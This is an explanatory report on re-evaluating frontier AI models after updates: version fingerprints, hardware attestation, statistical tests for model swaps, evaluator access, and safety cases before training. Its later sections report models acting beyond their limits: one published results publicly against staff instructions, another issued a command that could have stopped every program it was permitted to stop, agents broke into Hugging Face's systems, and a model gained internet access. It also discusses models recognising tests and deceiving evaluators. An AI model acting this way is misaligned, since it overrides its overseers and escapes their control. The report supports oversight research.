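Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. Otherwise, the company must keep the old version. Retraining the software to detect bone cancer would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

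The AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must check that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat the check after a "substantial modification". Unlike SB 53, the Act defines this term as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original check and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count.

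These rules work best for a product with a known purpose. The manufacturer of the X-ray software can say what the next version will do and test it on X-rays with known diagnoses. Heron has no single purpose. An update meant to make it better at programming might also make it better at breaking into computers, and that update would still pass a protocol that tested only programming.

Adding a hacking test to the protocol would help only with a danger the company had already thought of. The new version might have learned to deceive its testers, or to combine several harmless skills in a harmful way. Attackers also look for whatever the protocol left out, a problem that does not arise when a device checks for broken wrists. Passing the tests in a plan is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a general-purpose model than for a medical device.

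An advance plan could still work for some changes to Heron. The company could propose one to its outside evaluator in June, with limits like these:

| Planned change | Condition for release without a full assessment |
|---|---|
| Adjusting tone or adding a language | Refusals hold up in that tone or language, and no dangerous-capability score rises by more than 2 points from the evaluated version |
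| Storing the weights at lower precision | Refusals and dangerous-capability scores stay within the same limits |
| Making the biology filter stricter | The filter blocks every dangerous request it blocked before, and harmless requests still get answers |
| Reinforcement learning on programming, new tools or a looser filter | None: these always require a new assessment of the relevant risks |

The limits are invented, and the evaluator would need enough test attempts to tell a 2-point rise from chance. The plan should also expire after a few months, in case someone finds a better way to elicit Heron's abilities.

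The EU Code already requires some of the necessary information. A Model Report must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in ability and behaviour. The AI Office could compare that forecast with the next report. If the company had predicted a small improvement in hacking but Heron's score had doubled, the AI Office would have good reason to stop relying on its forecasts and ask for a full assessment of the next update, even if the company expected that update to be minor.

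## Can outsiders check that the model in use is the one that was evaluated?

Suppose a hospital reads Heron's system card in December to check whether it describes the model its staff now use. It doesn't, because the company has changed Heron three times since June, but the hospital can't see that from outside. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documents of 13 providers to see whether a customer like this hospital could find out. Seven of the providers develop models, and the other six are hosts, which run models on their own computers and sell access to them.

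To pass, a provider's documents had to contain all of the following:

- the exact version of the model that the safety evaluation tested;
- a version identifier that customers can see when they use the model through its API, the connection that lets other software send it requests;
- an explanation of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation, or narrow what the company claims on the basis of the old one.

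None of the 13 passed. The researchers also ran four small experiments on live systems and found, for example, that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on which service ran it, and that behaviour within one service could vary with the user's language. They could not tell what caused these differences, because no public record tied the running system to a particular evaluated version.

A study of public documents can't show that the evaluations were out of date, because a company may keep exact internal records and test every update without publishing either. Including hosts in the study was still useful. The developer usually publishes the evaluation and the host decides how to run the model, so a customer who buys through a host needs information from both.

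Abraham and Bucknall came to the same conclusion with a separate sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Their results for the developers show where the trail stops:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to choose a version that will not change | 5 |
| A list of which exact version each general name refers to | 2 |
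| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the running system is the evaluated one | 0 |

Anthropic is the only developer that names the tested version, but some of its scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but those scores don't describe the product itself. One person did all the scoring for this study, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score in the study means a lack of public evidence, not misconduct.

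### What a version name can prove

Some model names always refer to the same version, while others move to a new version whenever the company updates the model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* (tairc) describes similar moving names at Google, which also offers fixed ones. Moving names give customers improvements automatically, but evaluators need fixed ones.

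A fixed model name helps outsiders make this check only if the safety report uses the same name. OpenAI's API offers a version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025, but the system card lists the tested models as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", so an outsider can't match the scores to a dated version.

The outsider also has to trust the company to use the name honestly. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the version that does best in a safety test may be less useful to customers, so the company may have a reason to send one version to the evaluator and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The identifier wouldn't prevent a swap, but it would make a statement about "Heron" specific enough that someone could later show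 it to be false.

Services that use the same model name may also differ in what they add around the weights. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. The forum post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to nominally the same model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered rule that did not appear in the logged instructions. A customer can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden part of the service added it.

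### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is stronger evidence than a name. A program calculates this short number from the whole file of weights. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long, however large the file is. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that fingerprint.

Heron's company could publish the fingerprint of checkpoint A in June. In December, an inspector with access to the company's servers could calculate the fingerprint of the weights in use. If the two fingerprints match, the weights are identical to those of June.

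If the fingerprints don't match, the inspector knows only that something is different. Changing a single digit in one weight alters the fingerprint as completely as months of training would, so the size of the difference between two fingerprints doesn't indicate how much the model has changed.

| What the company does to Heron | Do the weights' fingerprints match? | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
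| Loosens the biology filter | Yes | Possibly large |
| Saves the same weights in another file format | No | None |
| Stores the weights at slightly lower precision | No | Probably small |
| Trains Heron to break into computers | No | Possibly large |

A mismatch is therefore a good reason to ask what changed, but it isn't evidence that the model has become more dangerous. A match doesn't prove that the model is safe either, because the filter in the first row is not part of the weights.

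The company can publish separate fingerprints for the weights, system prompt, filters and list of tools. In December only the filter's fingerprint would change, so the evaluator would know to repeat the biology tests. Someone could guess a short system prompt and check the guess against its fingerprint, so the company should add a secret random string to the prompt before calculating the fingerprint.

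Replicate, which hosts models, already identifies each version of a model by a hash, or fingerprint, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link between evaluation and product in their sample. Customers still have to trust Replicate to report the hash of the model that actually answered them, unless someone checks the machine running it.

### Asking the hardware

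Some processors can report what they are running, a feature called attestation. For Heron it could work like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the chip fingerprints the software that loads. That software then fingerprints Heron's weights, prompt and filters.
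3. The evaluator sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints together with this number.
5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those from June.

The random number prevents the company from replaying an old report. A successful check shows that a genuine chip has loaded the evaluated version, provided that the chip is secure and the evaluator has examined the fingerprinting software.

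But a large service uses thousands of machines, and a dishonest company could run the evaluated model on one machine for inspectors and a different model on the rest. Users can guard against this if their encrypted connection ends inside the machine that gave the report, so that no other machine can read their requests. This has to work for every machine in the service, at a price the company will accept.

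Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the technology is not yet ready for that scale. They write that tools such as secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and take less work to operate. Secure enclaves are protected areas within a computer, and zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it.

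### Comparing the answers

An evaluator with no access to the company's machines can still compare what the model writes. Two answers to the same question will often differ by chance, so the evaluator has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. Heron's evaluator could use it as follows:

1. In June, choose 25 prompts and save 10 answers to each.
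2. In December, send the same prompts and collect another 10 answers to each.
3. Line up pairs of answers to the same prompt and measure their similarity, which is the share of positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate the average similarity between pairs of June answers (J), between pairs of December answers (D), and between a June answer and a December answer (B).
5. Calculate the distance J + D − 2B.

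If the model hasn't changed, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If J and D are both 0.30 but B is only 0.22, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. To check whether chance could explain this, the evaluator pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again. The evaluator repeats this a thousand times and concludes that the model has changed if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one.

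Gao and colleagues used a test that compares a model's answers with those of the original version. With about 10 answers per prompt, it typically detected 77.4% of cases in which they had stored the model at lower precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights.

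The test can also detect further training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on programming data, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after one pass through the data. It might therefore detect Heron's September training from ordinary prose. But the Llama model was small and its answers were only 50 tokens long, so the test could work differently on a large model that reasons at length and uses tools.

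False alarms would be common if the evaluator ran the test often. At the 5% significance level, an unchanged Heron has a 93% chance of failing at least one of 52 weekly tests (1 − 0.95⁵²). The evaluator should repeat any failed test with fresh answers before accusing the company.

A confirmed change in a model's answers is still weak evidence that the model has become more dangerous. As tairc recounts, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in behaviour. The newer versions' code seemed less likely to run, but it did better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. The statistical test would have flagged the change in formatting as readily as a new hacking skill.

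*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically different from those of the real GPT-5. But the paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as honest either, because the test covers only the prompts in it. A company that recognized the evaluator's prompts could answer them with checkpoint A and everyone else's with checkpoint B. The evaluator should therefore keep the prompts private, make them look ordinary, and send them from accounts that the company can't identify.

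### Records of training

The checks so far concern the model that customers use. Records of computation can show whether the company has been training at all, even if it hasn't released the result. An inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the running time. Suppose Heron's company used 1,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of full speed:

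1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁴ operations

That is about 0.5% of the 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Heron's first training. A company that rents out the chips could confirm how many its customer used and for how long.

These records show that the chips were in use, but not what they were used for. The same chips can train Heron, answer customers' questions or run experiments that the company later abandons. The inspector would also need the training logs, which list each run and the checkpoint it produced. Even then, the company could train somewhere the inspector doesn't know about, and a short fine-tuning run is easier to hide than a large one. Computation records are therefore most useful for checking a company's own account. If it reports no training in September but 1,000 chips ran a training program all month, the records would show chip use that the company would have to explain.

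### Rights that an agreement can include

Most of these checks need the company's cooperation, so Heron's evaluator could ask for these rights in June:

| Right | Term in the agreement | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company reports any change to the weights, prompts, tools or filters ten business days in advance | The evaluator announces that its June results no longer apply |
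| Fixed version | Checkpoint A stays available for a year under a name that never moves | Customers can leave without a penalty |
| New tests | The evaluator gets the old and new checkpoints with the same tools | The company may not release the update |
| Audit | An inspector can check the fingerprints of the running system without warning | The company pays a fixed sum |
| Suspension | The company returns to checkpoint A if the new version crosses an agreed threshold | An arbitrator orders it to do so |

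The terms are invented, and real ones are mostly weaker. Abraham and Bucknall propose strengthening the right to be notified. A company would have to log and disclose any change to components such as prompts, filters or tools within a fixed period. If the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a set limit, the company would update its documentation. It would have to repeat the full evaluation only if capabilities or refusals changed substantially, or if a new dangerous capability appeared. This avoids treating every mismatch as a danger. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some private, so that the company can't tune the model to them.

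Customers' software already has some protection from sudden model changes. According to Anthropic's public documentation, a dated model name refers to a version that does not change, and OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods for retiring models. But fixed versions are eventually withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service planned to keep it for another 143 days. A customer that needs a version for longer, or wants compensation for an unannounced change, should write that into its contract.

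Other public terms make checking harder. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad rules against using the service to compete. Cohere, which scored second-highest for transparency, explicitly bans benchmarking. Developers can enforce these terms by cutting off a customer's access. Anthropic did this to OpenAI in July 2025 under a rule against competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect people who test models in good faith for research, audits or public oversight.

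In August 2024 the US government's AI testing institute, now called CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before and after release. Such memoranda usually record what both sides intend and set no penalty for breaking them. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK's AISI several versions of their filters to attack and details of how the safeguards worked. But AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

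Public agencies that buy AI services can also ask suppliers to notify them of model changes. tairc points to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that advises organizations to review their suppliers' release schedules, updates and procedures for managing change. The guidance is voluntary, so an agency has an enforceable right to notice only if its contract includes one. The contract could, for example, let the agency withhold payment for any month in which the supplier changed the model without notice.

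### How much access does an update need?

Once an outsider knows that a model has changed, someone has to decide how closely to examine the new version. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators in January 2026:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its answers and reasoning, with filters on or off; use earlier checkpoints and a version without safety training | Its system prompt and tools, the dangerous topics in its training data, and the safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
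| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, see the probability of each token, and see how the filters respond | Also its settings and the company's testing methods | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal calculations, and test the filters directly | Also details of the training data and full internal test reports | A large jump when the decision to release depends on the result |

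The lowest access level, AL1, lets evaluators use old checkpoints and turn off the filters, which customers normally can't do. Both are important for measuring the effect of an update. Charnock and colleagues still expect AL1 to reveal only obvious problems, partly because evaluators can query the model but not fine-tune it.

Heron's evaluator would need only AL1 for an update that added a language or adjusted the tone. For the September training, a sensible agreement would start with AL1 and require AL2 if the hacking score rose by more than a set amount.

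The evaluator also has to avoid comparing results from different levels of access. If it fine-tuned Heron in June but could only ask the model questions in September, Heron might appear to have become less capable, so the evaluator should test both checkpoints with the September methods.

Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days even for AL1, to match the EU Code's guideline. A month seems too long for an update that only changes the model's tone, but they allow companies to mix levels, giving less of one kind of access and more of another. They also mention that during a long evaluation the company may change the model so much that the evaluator ends up testing a different version from the one released. The agreement could require the company to give the evaluator the released version's fingerprint, so that both sides know whether this has happened.

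### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company could look up which checkpoint customers are using and which tests it passed. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such "embedded" evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same with employee-level access. Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control".

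Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed an accord at the White House. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the accord is voluntary and leaves companies with considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. A company that ignored it would face criticism but no legal penalty.

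Despite the promise of free publication, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

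Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main points:

- Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.
- Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize in public without revealing what they hide.

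Anthropic's other evaluators start with less access. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

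METR's access is probably enough to trace a model in use back to its tests, since a version number or fingerprint can be shared without revealing anything about the architecture. But METR may not make that check regularly. One of the six employees could do it quickly, and Anthropic could ask them to publish the result with each system card.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. On November 16 the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

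The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run it studies, but none of the four assessors is assigned to confirm that the model in ChatGPT is the one OpenAI evaluated.

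Assessors also have limited contact with staff. No assessor gets access to OpenAI's internal messages, according to an NPR story that HeadTopics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

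In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals make the restrictions look worse, because an employee who notices that the company has released an untested checkpoint may now hesitate to tell an assessor.

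### Secrecy, security and independence

Companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, since the same few organizations work for several companies. Anthropic deals with this partly by keeping METR's embedded team separate from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would protect secrets but require more experts, who are scarce.

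Redactions are a reasonable compromise as long as readers can tell what is missing. Apollo, for example, can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and OpenAI is not allowed to ask for one simply because a finding is unfavourable. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because details of how a company trained a model can be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of the model's danger. Checking a model's identity involves much less conflict, because the company can publish a fingerprint of the model without revealing its methods.

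Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train on them, or recognize them later and switch models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The same method could help an evaluator compare a model's answers over time.

Some evidence supports the security objection. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. Some of these tests deliberately use weaker safeguards. METR has disclosed that attackers stole a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and work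 at the company's site. An evaluator can also avoid much of the risk by requesting only the access an update requires.

These precautions take skill, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. That is a good argument against giving every applicant deep access, but it hardly applies to version names and fingerprints, which developers can publish without giving outsiders any access.

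Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessment team and choose which staff they meet. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for such work. The two companies already run a joint business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

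METR takes no payment for its evaluations and has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. It let companies withdraw quietly, set a high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes held back unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since other evaluators under the same pressure may not.

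Two honest experts can't disagree about whether two fingerprints match, so this check depends less on the evaluator's character than some others do. Experts can disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, for example, and a company could favour the more lenient expert. If Heron's agreement lets a second organization repeat the fingerprint check at random times, an evaluator who covered up a swap would risk being caught. Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028, and including a check like this would add little to their cost.

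## Do triggers work when a model keeps learning or is used before release?

Most re-evaluation triggers depend on a developer finishing a version, testing it and then releasing it. Heron fits this pattern, since checkpoint A stayed the same until checkpoint B replaced it in September. If Heron's weights instead changed a little every day while customers used it, there would be no new version to trigger a test. And if the company's own staff used Heron for months before its release, it could do harm before any rule tied to the release date applied.

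### When a model learns from its users

A chatbot that remembers a user's name usually stores it as text and reads it later, so its weights stay the same. Under continual learning, using the model changes its weights.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to explain the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malicious software and knows little about exploiting security flaws. After release, its weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions.

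Over six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses their requests, usually with good reason, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognize the style of formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. The original evaluation results are no longer accurate, although nobody attacked CodeBot or decided to update it.

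The loss of refusals is the best supported of these predictions, because Fraser and colleagues saw refusals weaken after training on ordinary questions and answers. But learning during use doesn't have to make a model less safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes to keep a system honest by continuing to train it after release. This training would reward honesty, while CodeBot gets worse because its training rewards it for satisfying users. The proposal depends on solving open research problems, including how to show that the system will not become much less honest over time.

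In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. The updates that leading companies documented later that year still came as separate versions, and in November OpenAI described research, internal use and public release as separate stages. But frequent updates can cause a similar problem. If a company updates a model twice in a month, an evaluator who needs 20 business days can't finish testing one version before the next arrives.

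### Keeping test results current

If Heron did learn from its users every day, the company could limit how far it may drift from the evaluated version before learning stops and a new evaluation begins. Oxford AIGI suggests such "drift bounds" but does not say what to measure. Scores for refusals and dangerous skills would be more useful than the distance between two sets of weights, which reveals little about danger. As with Heron's five updates, the company should measure drift from the evaluated version, not from the previous day's, since each day's change would be tiny.

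The company could also save and test snapshots on a schedule. If a full evaluation takes four weeks and the next starts as soon as the last one ends, the Heron in use will always be four to eight weeks ahead of the latest tested snapshot. To avoid this, the company could give customers only tested snapshots while a separate copy keeps learning. Customers would wait a month or two for improvements, but Heron would again have separate versions, and the usual triggers would work.

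Continuous testing finds problems sooner, but Oxford AIGI warns that a model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The company can prevent this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the tests out of the data the model learns from. Oxford AIGI also hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update, which might give an earlier warning than the model's answers do. It acknowledges that current methods are not ready.

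Finally, the company could return to the last tested version when something goes wrong. This is quick, and it works even if nobody understands the fault. But customers lose everything useful that Heron has learned since, and the fault may come back if Heron learns from the same conversations again. The company therefore needs a log of what Heron learned from, so it can remove the cause.

Personal versions would be harder to test. Suppose each of 10,000 customers has a copy of Heron that learns from that customer alone. If evaluators test 300 random copies and find none dangerous, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all copies, or about 100, are dangerous, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Each copy would need its own automatic drift limit, and any copy that exceeded it would need a full evaluation.

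Serving only tested snapshots is the safest of these options for a model that could do serious harm. Quick tests and a saved version also help, but neither replaces a full evaluation.

### A pause before any release

Before release, companies use new models internally to do research and find faults, often with access to internal code and systems. The rules for internal use are weaker than those for release. OpenAI's framework for EU and Californian law covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models requires the company to publish an analysis, but not to test the model before using it.

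OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When OpenAI gave its staff limited, monitored access, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when something blocked them, but this one often kept trying, sometimes against its instructions. In one case, staff told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on a public website, and the model published them there.

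OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has checked it.
4. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.

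The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay was a sensible test, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem because OpenAI gave no figures, chose situations it already knew about, and judged the severity itself. The model also might not attempt the same thing twice, so a replay can go well by luck. One of the misses OpenAI rated "low-severity" was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

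An incident triggered this re-evaluation, and OpenAI could act early because few people had access and the company was watching. But limited access does not protect everyone. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, before any release.

### How a suspicion about Astra changed the work

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary tests and experts' assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a High-risk model, and also during development if the model is Critical, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

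OpenAI therefore paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describe the position on August 18:

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks |
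| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold |
| Astra training and tests that met the new security rules | Continued |
| Other work with Astra | Paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, with safety research first |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continued, partly to gather evidence for the large run |
| Work on products for customers | Continued |

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the suspicion about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, and the two-week stop in particular followed the break-in. As a direct result of the suspicion, OpenAI began requiring monitoring on August 7 whenever Astra used tools. Previously, it had required this only for training and evaluations. If the monitor raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates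 that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers.

OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm its suspicion. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the material in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and experts tried Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. If the trigger had required proof, all of Astra's development could have continued under the old security rules during those 25 days. "Cannot rule out" is a better condition for restricting work than proof, even though it will sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be less dangerous than suspected.

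A complete stop would have had a drawback too, because OpenAI had to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was. A rule for internal models should therefore name the tests that may continue during a pause and the security those tests need.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, but held back some smaller experiments. On September 20 a research model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports an 11-day pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. This time OpenAI mainly retested the containment, because a fault there had caused the pause.

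### Requiring a safety case before training continues

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat safety cases as arguments about whether to deploy a system. A developer that prepares a safety case only for release has none covering the months of training before it. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers also use safety cases to justify decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning.

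On September 28, 2026, during its pause, OpenAI adopted a version of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

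OpenAI's proposal moves the trigger from release to training. Under a release rule, Heron's company could run its September training first and test the result before customers received it. Under OpenAI's proposal, it would need to argue before the run that the training itself would not cause harm, for example through an agent that attacks another company's computers. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the argument has to cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

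OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do not replace OpenAI's separate safety reviews before internal use and release. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

### Who judges the case?

Under the September guidelines, someone from another team writes a "dissent report" that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review it. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors and the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents.

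Requiring only one veto is a safeguard, because colleagues who want to proceed cannot outvote the head of safety. But everyone with a veto is a senior manager at a company that loses money when training stops. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Staff may know about faults that the chief scientist never hears about.

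The dissent report works only if employees feel free to write a damaging one. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi quotes his argument that the remedy has to change the companies' culture, not just particular rules or laws. A company could help by letting employees send dissent reports directly to the board or an outside auditor.

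Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that a developer misses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports on a three-week pilot in July and August, in which METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. A safety case written in early July could have relied on that system without mentioning these weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact.

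OpenAI says the work of the assessors it appointed in November complements its safety cases, but none of the assessors has a veto. A modest next step would be for an outside reviewer to give a written opinion before each large run, even if OpenAI kept the final decision.

### What evidence can exist before the run?

Before a training run, a developer can't test the model that the run will produce, but it can test the starting checkpoint, check the training tasks for ways to earn a high score by cheating, attack its own containment, and try the training method in smaller runs. OpenAI used smaller runs this way in August.

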